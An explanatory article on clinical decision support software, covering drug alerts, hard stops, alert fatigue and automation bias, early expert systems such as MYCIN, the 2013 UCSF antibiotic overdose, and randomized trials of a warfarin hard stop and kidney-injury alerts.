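# Clinical decision support systems and the division of review between software and clinicians

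## What clinical decision support is and how review is divided

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, warnings or recommendations to help them make decisions about care. It ranges from a one-line reminder to a family doctor that a patient is due a flu shot to a program that marks a suspicious shadow on a scan. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) dates its first use to the 1980s. Since then, much of it has moved into the electronic medical record, where hospitals and practices keep notes, test results and orders, so clinicians now see it while doing other work.

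Most of this software is designed for a clinician to look at the output, judge whether it suits the patient and then decide. Review responsibility is the duty to make that check before anyone acts, and to be accountable for it. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an evidence review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), found moderate-strength evidence linking decision support for drug orders to fewer medication errors, and weaker evidence linking it to less harm from drugs. The review also found that clinicians dismissed a high share of alerts, and it listed overdependence on alerts as an unintended consequence.

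### The main kinds

Drug alerts compare a new order with the patient's record. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the example of software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more toxic when potassium is low. Order sets are used earlier and give the clinician a prepared group of orders, such as those for admission to intensive care, from which to pick what the patient needs. Reminders cover care that nobody has ordered yet, such as an overdue vaccination, a mammogram or a diabetic patient's regular blood test.

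Risk scores combine several facts about a patient into an estimate of what may happen. One of the FDA's examples predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood marker of heart strain. Hospital versions can recalculate as new readings arrive and alert staff when a patient seems to be getting worse. Image-analysis software marks what looks abnormal in X-rays, scans or endoscopy video.

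The newest kind is the language-model adviser. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems trained on text that produce free-form answers. A clinician gives the adviser a question or draft notes, and it returns diagnoses to consider or an objection to the plan. Reviewing its answer differs from reviewing a conventional drug alert, which follows a written rule that a pharmacist can look up. The model's answer has no such rule behind it and can be fluent but wrong, so the clinician has to check whether the advice is medically sound.

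### One prescription, from order to bedside

A doctor might order propranolol to slow the fast heartbeat of a hospital patient whose list of diagnoses includes asthma. The drug can also narrow the airways. She chooses the drug, dose and timing on a screen. *On the alert*, a report of a European workshop, explains that such order-entry systems remove handwriting and transcription errors, and that many also check a drug database during prescribing. The software finds the conflict with asthma and opens a warning window.

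The window is an interruptive alert if the doctor cannot finish the order until she responds. She may cancel the order or override the alert, which means proceeding despite it, for example because the asthma entry dates from childhood and lung tests have since ruled the disease out. A hard stop blocks the order, and the person placing it cannot override it. For instance, patients take methotrexate for arthritis once a week, so a system might refuse an order for a daily dose until a pharmacist clears it. A Yale review team quoted in the trade publication TechTarget defines hard stops to include both absolute blocks and blocks that a third party can lift.

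If the doctor overrides the alert, the order in a typical hospital goes next to a pharmacist, who checks it against the patient's other drugs and test results and can phone the doctor. The pharmacist may see the same alert, with or without the doctor's reason for dismissing it. Once the pharmacist approves the order, a technician or a dispensing machine selects the package, and a bar-code scan matches it to the order. At the bedside, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package, and the software checks the patient, drug, dose and time against the order. The nurse also observes the patient and may notice symptoms such as wheezing.

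These checks do not all test the same thing. The doctor, the alert software and the pharmacist check whether propranolol is right for this man. The bar-code scans confirm only that he is getting what the doctor ordered, so they cannot catch a wrong order. The nurse can still catch the error by judgment, but she has to doubt an order that a doctor and a pharmacist have both approved, just after the screen has confirmed a match.

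### How attention fails, and two measures of accuracy

Clinicians should ignore most order-entry alerts, because the vast majority are clinically inconsequential, according to AHRQ's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a reference page on patient safety. Overriding alerts becomes harmful when it turns into a habit. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention to alerts when many of them are irrelevant or repeated. For example, a doctor who has dismissed thirty trivial interaction warnings in a morning may also dismiss the next one, which concerns a dangerous bleed. AHRQ cites a study in which primary care clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs received more than 100 alerts a day, and reports that clinicians override most order-entry warnings, including "critical" ones. Its suggestions include removing inconsequential alerts and letting only the severe ones interrupt. Developers have been slow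 to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient suffers harm that a removed alert might have prevented.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician follows wrong advice, such as a dose that the software calculated from a mistyped weight. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something the system did not flag, as when a radiologist overlooks a visible tumor because the software did not mark it. According to the FDA, the bias increases when a situation calls for urgent action, because the user has no time to consider anything else.

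How much trust a system's output warrants depends partly on its sensitivity and positive predictive value. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags. If 20 patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an alarm fires for 16 of them, its sensitivity is 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. If the same alarm also fires for 98 patients without sepsis, 16 of its 114 alarms are correct, so its positive predictive value is 14%.

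The second number depends heavily on where the hospital uses the software. Write *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the share of healthy patients who set off a false alarm, and *p* for the share of all patients who have the condition. Then

positive predictive value = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In the example, 2% of 1,000 patients have sepsis and the false-alarm rate is 10%. On a unit where 20% of patients have sepsis, the same software, with the same *s* and *f*, produces 160 true alarms and 80 false ones per 1,000 patients, and positive predictive value rises to 67%. Staff on the first unit get about six false alarms for every true one and have good reason to stop hurrying to the bedside. On the second unit, most alarms are correct, and the risk shifts toward staff believing the false ones.

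### Five arrangements

Hospitals can divide the work between software and clinicians in several ways. The most important difference is what happens when the clinician pays no attention.

| Arrangement | Example | Result if the clinician gives it no thought |
|---|---|---|
| Software informs | A low potassium result appears beside a digoxin order | Care continues as if the software were absent |
| Software recommends, clinician decides | A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat | No treatment starts until the clinician chooses one, though the first on the list is the easiest choice |
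| Software prepares an order for sign-off | A complete treatment plan waits for a signature | A reflexive click turns the draft into the order |
| Software blocks an order | A hard stop on daily methotrexate for arthritis | The patient does not get the drug, even if the block is mistaken |
| Software acts, clinician audits afterwards | A program renews a repeat prescription and a doctor later reads a sample of renewals | The action stands, and an error can reach the patient before anyone looks |

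Official descriptions mostly fit the first three rows. *Digital solutions for decision support in general practice*, a review of tools for Danish family doctors, describes software that gives a reminder or an alert, which the doctor weighs with everything else before making the final decision. The FDA describes software that drafts a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment. The plan should then be "reviewed, revised, and finalized" by a clinician.

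In practice, the rows overlap. A recommendation with its box already ticked is much like an order awaiting signature, and a doctor who signs two hundred orders a day is doing almost no review. Researchers and standards bodies have developed formal scales of autonomy to describe these gradations. Auditing afterwards differs more from the other rows. A doctor who reads last week's renewals can find a pattern of errors and have someone correct the program, but the check comes too late for the patients in the sample unless the harm develops slowly enough to be reversed.

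### MYCIN and the "Greek Oracle"

The adviser's role goes back to the early expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised on antibiotics for serious infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by members of the project, recounts that the group first planned a program to monitor prescriptions and warn of inappropriate antibiotics. They then realized that such a monitor would need expertise in choosing antibiotics, and that a program with that expertise could just as well give consultations. Having physicians type in the data also avoided the need to link the three separate Stanford computers that held the pharmacy, laboratory and bacteriology records. The group modeled the program on the infectious disease consultant, a specialist who advises the treating physician.

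Physicians could question MYCIN's reasoning and reject drugs it recommended. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* reproduces a session in which the program works through 43 numbered questions about a 34-year-old man with meningitis. The user types WHY to see the rule behind a question and HOW to see what supports an intermediate conclusion. When the program recommends ampicillin with gentamicin, the user rejects ampicillin and gets gentamicin with penicillin as the next choice.

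MYCIN's advice was good by the standard of the day. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave ten difficult meningitis cases to the program and to Stanford clinicians. Eight outside specialists then rated the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for five Stanford faculty members. Ten cases are few, and the specialists often disagreed with one another, but the result does not suggest that poor advice was the obstacle.

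Yet no hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter by the project's members, attributes this mostly to mundane causes. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour, much of it spent retyping laboratory results stored on other computers, and most physicians were already satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. The group's next program, ONCOCIN, helped manage cancer chemotherapy and went into limited clinical use in 1981. Using ONCOCIN took 5 to 7 minutes and replaced a paper form that the doctor would have filled in anyway. The doctor could accept or change its treatment plan.

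Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie called the design of INTERNIST-1, a diagnostic program at the University of Pittsburgh, a "Greek Oracle" because the physician supplies the facts and then waits while the program works out the answer. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that this ambitious model had contributed to the poor acceptance of diagnostic systems. Miller (2010) reported in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* that a clinician needed 60 to 90 minutes per case to translate the findings into the program's vocabulary, enter them and watch it work. He added that the developers came to see that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is hard.

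Their successor program, Quick Medical Reference, was a set of tools that answered in seconds to a few minutes. A physician could propose a diagnosis and see which findings it explained, which findings it predicted but the patient lacked, and which findings were worth checking next. The physician thus reasoned first and used the software to critique the result. The developers based their argument for this design on their experience with their own project, without a trial comparing the two designs. Their concern about slow answers no longer applies, because a language model replies in seconds. Their other concern still does, because a physician who receives a finished diagnosis before forming her own view has less to check it against.

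### What a review needs

These histories and the failures of attention above point to four conditions that a review needs in order to work.

The first limit on clinicians' review is time. Reviewing 100 alerts a day for one minute each takes an hour and forty minutes. The FDA considers it unlikely that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision can examine the basis of a recommendation.

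The reviewer also needs to know which facts about the patient the software used, which were missing, how it got from them to the recommendation, and how well it has performed on similar patients. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands were an early attempt to supply this information, and physicians surveyed by the Stanford group rated explanation the most important requirement of an advice-giving program. More text is not always better, and the FDA warns against information overload. Whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation is part of the legal test in the United States for which software is not regulated as a medical device.

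The third condition is skill, because an explanation helps only a person who can judge whether it is sound. A resident may lack the experience to doubt a specialist program. An experienced doctor may lose some of the ability to judge explanations after years of regular work with automated help, which is known as deskilling.

The last part of review is the authority to refuse. The physician in the MYCIN session could strike out a drug, and the ONCOCIN doctor could rewrite the plan. A hard stop moves this authority from the prescriber to whoever can lift the block, which is safe only if that person can be reached. Formal permission to refuse may also have little effect where a manager counts overrides or a junior nurse has to challenge a senior doctor's order.

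Review can fail if the person responsible lacks any one of four things: time to check the output, access to the basis for it, the knowledge to judge it, or the freedom to reject it. Evaluating a particular system therefore means checking for all four, and a signature in the record does not show that the reviewer had any of them.

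## Drug alerts and the 2013 overdose at UCSF

In 2013, staff at a children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old patient about 39 times his usual dose of Septra, a common antibiotic. The hospital had computerized ordering, dose alerts for doctors and pharmacists, a dispensing robot and bar-code scanning at the bedside. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician who writes on patient safety, heard about the case at a hospital meeting, interviewed the people involved and made it the central story of his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). The accounts that follow are based on his reporting, and the staff explained their reasoning to him after they knew the outcome.

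### The right number in the wrong unit

The boy had NEMO deficiency syndrome, a rare condition that causes recurrent infections, and he took one Septra pill twice a day at home. He came to the hospital for a colonoscopy to examine an intestinal polyp. According to Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, first entered the dose in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A pharmacist told her to change the dose to 160 milligrams, the amount in one pill. She typed 160, but Epic, the hospital's record system, defaulted to the unit last used, so the order became 160 milligrams per kilogram.

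The order was for 160 milligrams per kilogram, and each pill counts as 160 milligrams, so the number of pills equaled the patient's weight in kilograms. The result was 38½ pills, which several accounts round to 39.

Wachter recounts in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that an overdose alert then opened on the resident's screen and she clicked out of it. AHRQ adds that colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts." In *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine*, a report of a talk by Wachter, Seegert (2015) writes that the system could not distinguish a serious error from a minor inaccuracy. The resident therefore had reason to feel safe, because the number on the screen was the one a pharmacist had just asked for and there was little sign that this alert was more serious than the ones she closed all day.

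The pharmacist also got an overdose alert and clicked out of it. In Lean Blog's podcast interview *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says that the pharmacist was working with three colleagues in a space the size of a Winnebago motor home, while alerts kept coming up for other drugs. The screen again showed the expected 160, and a doctor had now approved the order. The interviewer, Mark Graban, recalls from the book that the pharmacist also knew she was a good doctor and assumed she was following some new protocol.

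### The robot, the scanner and the nurse

The approved order went to a $7 million dispensing robot, which packed the pills in sealed, bar-coded packets as it would have for any approved order. Wachter points out that a technician would once have filled the order by hand from a big jar, and would probably have stopped about halfway through to ask the pharmacist about it. Nobody had designed this safety check, which came with the manual work, and the hospital lost it when the robot took over.

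The nurse was covering an unfamiliar floor. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that she had worked at the hospital for ten months, that the dose seemed high to her, and that she decided against checking with the head nurse because the head nurse was busy. She also knew that the order must have gone through a doctor and a pharmacist. So she scanned the first pill, and the system showed that 38 more were due.

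As in the propranolol example, the package matched an incorrect order. In Wachter's words, "the barcode's job is to defend the order." The nurse took the match as confirmation of the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research program, which would have explained the quantity. Salber reports that the boy's mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure. He therefore had no reason to object, and he swallowed them all.

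Hours later he had a grand mal seizure, which convulses the whole body, and stopped breathing. He recovered after about one extra week in intensive care. UCSF fired nobody, and Seegert reports that the hospital later changed the record system and its procedures.

Wachter counts five or six points at which someone could have caught the error. Successive checks protect a patient much less if each person treats the earlier approvals as evidence that the order is correct. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse each miss one error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one error in a thousand gets past all three, but the rate rises to one in a hundred if the nurse accepts whatever the other two have approved.

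The nurse came closest to stopping this order. She told Wachter that she found it strange, so she knew enough to stop it, but she didn't feel she could halt the process and ask. Wachter wants hospitals to let any member of staff do that without penalty. In an interview with PSNet, AHRQ's patient-safety website, he also notes that a worried nurse could once tap the doctor on the shoulder, whereas the doctor may now be two floors away, typing.

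### How clinicians stop reading alerts

The resident and the pharmacist were used to frequent alerts. According to Wachter, UCSF's doctors received 30,000 pop-up alerts in a month and its pharmacists 160,000, or roughly 1,000 and 5,300 a day across each group. Monitors in the intensive care units produced another 2.5 million alerts a month. One nurse there answered "Silence" when an interviewer asked how she would know to be scared about a patient.

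Much of the harm from drug alerts comes from their low relevance. Doctors find the habit of dismissing them hard to unlearn because dismissing an alert is nearly always right. When it is wrong, the harm may appear days later or on another ward, where nobody connects it with the dismissed alert. Wachter argues that each needless alert strengthens the habit, and he rejects the common view that such an alert is harmless if the doctor can simply dismiss it.

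Repetition and workload could each make this worse. A doctor who renews the same two drugs for the same patient every few months may see an identical interaction warning each time and stop noticing it. A doctor with a full waiting room may still notice every warning but have no time to work out which ones contain new information. Rewording or rotating a repeated alert might help with repetition but would do nothing about workload.

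Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested these two explanations in their 2017 paper, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They called the first desensitization, meaning that clinicians respond less to an alert as they see it repeatedly over time. The second was cognitive overload, which they linked to the amount and complexity of work and the effort of telling informative alerts from uninformative ones. Their study was a retrospective cohort, based on existing records of what clinicians had done.

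According to PSNet's summary, primary care clinicians were more likely to override alerts when one patient set off several. Overall workload made no difference, and clinicians did not become steadily less responsive to the same alert over time. These findings suggest that the number of alerts per patient matters more than gradual fatigue over the years. However, the study's design does not rule out another explanation. Patients who set off many alerts tend to be taking many drugs, and their doctors may already know about the combinations and have good reason to override the alerts.

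AHRQ takes the broader view that alert fatigue grows with exposure to alerts and with heavier use of order-entry systems. This is compatible with the position of Ancker and colleagues if heavier use mostly means more alerts per patient. But the two positions would lead to different priorities. A hospital that followed Ancker and colleagues would start with the patients who set off five warnings at once and focus less on how many alerts each doctor sees in a week.

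The number of patients harmed by alert fatigue is much less certain. AHRQ says that few studies have counted injuries related to it. It cites a 2011 *Boston Globe* investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to staff failing to heed alarms from patient monitors, which are different from drug alerts. Wachter told PSNet about a study of about 100,000 reported medication errors, 6% of which were attributed to technology. He thinks this is probably too low, because a person classifying an error missed by a doctor who had "57 other alerts that day" might well blame the doctor.

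### Override rates, and whether the overrides were wrong

The standard figures on alert overrides come from *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006), a review of 17 papers on how physicians respond to drug safety alerts. It found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Van der Sijs and colleagues interpreted the results using the psychologist James Reason's theory of accidents, the source of the "Swiss cheese" image, in which an accident happens when the holes in several layers of defense line up. In this theory, the alert system can itself create the conditions for a mistake by firing for patients who are not at risk, failing to fire for some who are, giving unclear warnings or interrupting work unnecessarily.

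Later figures are no lower. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a 2022 study of two Saudi hospitals, counted 4.4 million alerts for 5.1 million prescribed medications. Outpatient orders produced 38 alerts per 100 medications, and inpatient orders produced 323, or more than three per medication. Clinicians overrode 95% of the alerts, and for 37.7% the record contained no reason.

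*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) examined only warnings about two drugs taken together, for inpatients at one large hospital. The 92,272 orders set off 7,098 of these alerts, about one for every 13 orders, and physicians overrode 92% of them. Physicians will have seen other kinds of alert too, but the override rate suggests that making one type fairly rare is not enough to get clinicians to act on it.

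A 95% override rate does not necessarily indicate negligence. If only 5 alerts in 100 call for a change to the order, a doctor who reads every alert and decides perfectly will override 95 of them, while a doctor who closes all 100 unread will have a rate of 100%. A hospital that knows only the override rate can hardly distinguish the two. It also needs to know which alerts deserved a change and what clinicians did with those.

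Van der Sijs and colleagues similarly distinguish appropriate alerts from useful ones. An alert may be correct about two drugs and still be useless to a cardiologist who combined them on purpose and has already scheduled the blood tests. They conclude that overriding may often be justified, and that harm after an override is not always preventable. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, also set out to review how often alerts are overridden, why, and whether the overrides are appropriate.

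Judging whether an override was appropriate requires going back to the patient's record. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* did this for primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Between 2009 and 2011, their systems generated 24,849 drug interaction alerts from a list already screened to reduce unimportant warnings. Clinicians accepted 40%, a much higher share than in the hospitals above. The researchers then randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and assessed all 496.

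The researchers judged 338 of the overrides, or 68.2%, appropriate. The other 158 put patients at increased risk of harm, including 34 that raised the risk of serotonin syndrome (a dangerous reaction to drugs that raise the brain chemical serotonin), 26 that raised the risk of heart damage, and about 45 that raised the risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure. This does not mean that 158 patients fell ill. The researchers chose these clinicians because they overrode alerts most often, so the results do not show that a third of all clinicians' overrides are inappropriate.

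Whether clinicians can safely override an alert also depends on its type. In the Saudi hospitals, reviewers assessed a sample of 307 alerts and found that clinicians were most often wrong to override drug allergy warnings, where the consequences range from hives to anaphylactic shock. An average over all types would hide this, because warnings about duplicate prescriptions are so common and clinicians can usually dismiss them safely.

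### An illustrative week of alerts

The numbers in this example are invented. A prescriber receives 100 alerts a day, of which 4 should change what she does. Reading an alert properly and checking it against the patient's record takes 30 seconds, so reviewing them all takes 50 minutes a day. Over a five-day week, she receives 500 alerts, 20 of them important, and needs a little over four hours to review them.

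Suppose she closes half of the alerts unread, and the important ones look like the rest. She saves about two hours and misses 10 of the 20 important alerts. The hospital then installs a filter that removes 400 of the 480 unimportant alerts and, by mistake, one important one. Whether the filter helps depends on how she handles the remaining 99.

| Prescriber | Alerts in the week | Reading time | Important alerts missed | Override rate |
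|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every alert | 500 | 4 h 10 min | 0 of 20 | 96% |
| Reads half | 500 | 2 h 5 min | 10 of 20 | 98% |
| Has the filter and reads nine in ten | 99 | 45 min | About 3 of 20 | 83% |
| Has the filter and still reads half | 99 | 25 min | 10 or 11 of 20 | 90% |

Write *m* for the number of important alerts, *l* for the share of them that the filter loses, and *i* for the share of the remaining alerts that she closes unread. Then

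important alerts missed = *m*[*l* + (1 − *l*)*i*].

With *m* = 20, *l* = 0.05 and *i* = 0.1, the result is 2.9. If *i* stays at 0.5, it is 10.5, slightly worse than having no filter. The filter makes up for its own mistakes only if clinicians become more attentive once the useless alerts are gone. The hospital cannot assume they will, because the habit of ignoring alerts formed over years and may persist.

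The last column shows why the override rate is a poor measure of safety. The rate differs by only two percentage points between the prescriber who misses nothing and the one who misses half of the important alerts. It drops in both rows with the filter, including the one where patients are a little worse off.

Real prescribers are probably better than this at spotting serious warnings, because they know their patients and can recognize some dangerous drug pairs at a glance. The UCSF resident had fewer such cues, since the drug and the number were both what she expected.

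### Removing alerts without losing the ones that matter

AHRQ suggests deleting trivial alerts and using more of the patient data already in the record to decide when the remaining alerts appear. A warning that a drug can injure the kidneys, for instance, could appear only for patients whose test results put them at high risk. AHRQ also suggests tiering alerts by severity, so that serious warnings look different from minor ones. In the UCSF case, for example, an alert for a 39-fold overdose needed to stand out from alerts for small discrepancies. Hospitals can also block the most dangerous orders outright, although this carries its own risks.

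A primary care quality-improvement program at the US Department of Veterans Affairs applied several of these ideas and also taught doctors how to manage their alerts. AHRQ says this led to a small but meaningful reduction in alerts. As the example above shows, fewer alerts help patients only if clinicians then read more of the ones that remain.

Even people who find drug alerts useless have trouble deciding which ones to remove. For *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts* (2008), van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues collected a month of overridden alerts at a hospital that used the Dutch national drug database. They showed the most frequently overridden interaction warnings to 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists and asked whether the hospital could safely turn each one off for everybody.

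Suppressing alerts hospital-wide looked problematic. Physicians differed in what they knew about the drugs, so a warning that was redundant for one could be new information for another. Wards also differed in how they monitored patients. For example, an alert about a drug that raises potassium is redundant on a ward that tests potassium every morning, but may be the only safeguard on a ward that does not. The researchers also doubted that some of the reasons people gave for suppressing alerts were safe. They proposed studying narrower changes, such as tailoring alerts to the clinician's specialty, or replacing a pop-up with a quiet notice while staff measure the relevant blood levels and the results stay within limits.

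A related approach is to give prescribers and pharmacists different alerts, which a systematic review that PSNet summarizes concluded was the most successful way to reduce alert fatigue. At UCSF, the doctor and the pharmacist both received an overdose warning and dismissed it. The pharmacist would have been more likely to notice the overdose warning in a list of only large dose errors, without interactions that the doctor had already considered. But a pharmacist who no longer sees an alert cannot catch a doctor's mistake in dismissing it.

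Software could also learn which alerts to withhold. After a visit to IBM, Wachter described a system that would look through past responses, find that clinicians always click out of a certain alert for a certain kind of patient, and stop showing it. But clicks show only what clinicians did, not whether they were right. About a third of the overrides in the Harvard-affiliated sample were inappropriate, and a filter trained on clicks alone would count all of these, like the two dismissals at UCSF, as evidence that the alerts were unnecessary.

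Filtering alerts is safer when it takes into account what happened to patients after clinicians overrode them. In a study summarized by PSNet, researchers used an automated method to link antibiotic alerts with what patients received. They found that overridden alerts were associated with dosing errors, and that in many cases the overdose reached the patient and caused symptoms. They then used these results to refine the alerts, and could remove some useless ones based on patient outcomes rather than on how often doctors closed them.

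*Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a 2026 national survey of Swiss physicians, found complaints about missing alerts as well as excessive ones. One physician described a system that accepted dangerously high doses for newborns. Another reported that two patients taking blood thinners had lumbar punctures, in which a doctor passes a needle into the spine, after no alert appeared. The survey also recorded a mix-up between milligrams and milliliters of an opioid, similar to the 2013 error at UCSF.

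## Trials of a hard stop for warfarin and of kidney-injury alerts

A hospital whose doctors dismiss most drug warnings can make an important warning harder to dismiss, or warn doctors about a condition they often miss. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and Yale tested these two approaches in randomized trials. The Pennsylvania hard stop for warfarin prevented many risky orders but delayed treatment for four patients. The Yale kidney-injury alert did not help patients overall, and at two of the six hospitals, more patients died when their doctors received it.

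### Blocking warfarin with an antibiotic

Warfarin prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. That risk is much higher in patients who also take trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the UCSF overdose. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, quotes the epidemiologist Brian Strom as calling this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter." Pharmacists at Penn already phoned prescribers who ordered both drugs, but 166 inpatients still received the combination in one year, according to *Optimizing Use of Drugs*, a set of slides from Strom's research center, CCEB.

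In a trial published in 2010, Strom's team compared the phone calls with a pop-up window that blocked the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, they randomly assigned half of 1,981 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to the pop-up. The window opened whenever these prescribers ordered both drugs at once, or ordered one for a patient with an active order for the other.

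The team called this a "nearly" hard stop because prescribers could get past it, though the team had deliberately made doing so inconvenient. A prescriber could state on the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems. To prescribe it for any other reason, including to treat an existing infection, the prescriber had to phone the pharmacist and bypass the ordering system.

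The block had a large effect on orders. Prescribers did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. An alert that only requires a response seems to achieve much less. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, tested one for warfarin taken with anti-inflammatory painkillers, and it did not reduce joint prescribing compared with a passive notice.

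Strom's team counted every order prescribers dropped as the desired response. This measures compliance with the rule, so a doctor who gave up on a drug the patient needed would count as a success. The ten-minute limit may also have made usual practice look worse than it was, because a pharmacist could call after the limit had passed.

Two patients waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. Penn Medicine says that none of the four was harmed, though Strom's slides describe the problem as delayed access to life-sustaining therapy. A safety board reviewing every alert stopped the trial in February 2007, about a month early. The board existed because the university's ethics committee had thought the pop-up so obviously beneficial that withholding it from the control group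 might be unethical.

PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) notes that the hospitals abandoned the pop-up and went back to phone calls. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason. The reported results cover orders and delays but not bleeds prevented, so they do not show whether the pop-up did more good than harm.

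During a phone call, a pharmacist could raise the problem and hear the prescriber's reasons. With the pop-up, whoever wrote the rule had decided, before seeing any of these patients, that preventing *Pneumocystis* justified the combination and that every other reason needed a pharmacist's help. Even a resident who knew the patient best could no longer order the combination for another reason on her own.

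Sometimes the rule comes from outside the hospital. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, health-care administrators describe using alerts in the record system to apply the state's legal limits on opioid prescriptions. One said that prescribers "cannot prescribe for more than that."

### An alert for kidney injury

Acute kidney injury, an abrupt loss of kidney function, affects about 15% of hospital patients. It causes no symptoms, and doctors record the diagnosis in fewer than half of cases. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested whether alerting doctors to the condition would improve outcomes. They enrolled 6,030 adults at four teaching and two non-teaching hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. All had a recent rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood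 when the kidneys work poorly.

The record system randomized each patient when a clinician opened the chart. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared every time someone with authority to place orders opened the chart. Agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis silenced the alert for that clinician for 48 hours. From the pop-up, clinicians could add kidney injury to the patient's problem list and follow a link to a set of blood, urine and imaging tests. In the usual-care group, the software logged the alerts without displaying them.

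The main outcome, worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days, occurred in 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without. The relative risk was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), so the data are compatible with anything from a 7% reduction in risk to a 13% increase. The researchers had decided beforehand that a 20% reduction would justify interrupting clinicians, and this result makes a reduction of that size very unlikely.

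Clinicians noticed the kidney-injury alert. They documented the diagnosis for 70.0% of patients in the alert group, compared with 63.0% under usual care, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4%, compared with 34.8%. They requested a kidney specialist for about 24% of patients in both groups.

Unlike the Pennsylvania pop-up, this alert left every decision to the clinician, but it gave little help in making one. It reported the diagnosis but did not identify, for example, which of the patient's drugs might be damaging the kidneys. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and contrast their alert with a successful children's program that identified such drugs. The condition also has many causes and no proven general treatment. A typical patient's alert reached seven clinicians, each of whom had to respond to it and then work out what, if anything, to do.

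### The deaths at the non-teaching hospitals

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients (15.6%) in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 33 of 386 (8.6%) under usual care. If the alert had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about three times in 1,000 (*P* = 0.003). Adjusting for age, severity of illness and other factors reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58. The death rate at these hospitals two years earlier was also 8.6%, so the rate in the usual-care group was not unusually low.

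The researchers had added a comparison between hospitals to their plan before the alert went live at these two, but they grouped the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. There are 31 ways to split six hospitals into two groups, and choosing a grouping afterwards can make a chance difference look more convincing. A test for differences in the death rate across all six hospitals, which does not depend on the grouping, gave a borderline *P* value of 0.05.

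Total deaths were also the same, at 8.9% in each group. By subtraction, the four teaching hospitals had 213 deaths among 2,680 patients with the alert and 232 among 2,585 without it. This difference was well within what chance could produce, but blaming the alert for the extra deaths at the other two hospitals raises the question of whether it prevented some at these four.

Nobody found a mechanism. Perry Wilson, who led the trial, recounts in The BMJ's *The challenge of minimal risk in e-alert trials* (2021) that his team first checked whether they had mixed up the two groups. They then looked for harmful fluids and missed tests, and reviewed every death at the two hospitals. The patients had died of common causes such as heart failure, cancer and sepsis. The trial report suggests that alerts might distract clinicians from more important care, or lead them to act unnecessarily for fear of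 being sued. It also says smaller hospitals may lack safeguards that larger ones have.

Wilson and colleagues call the finding hypothesis-generating, although they also write that their assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect." "Hypothesis-generating" fits the evidence better. The deaths justify close monitoring of similar alerts but do not establish that this alert caused any of them.

### Later kidney trials

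In *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave doctors clearer advice than the Yale alert did by combining an alert with a care bundle, a set of recommended steps for managing kidney injury. In this trial of 2,208 hospital patients, doctors diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but the patients' kidneys recovered no better.

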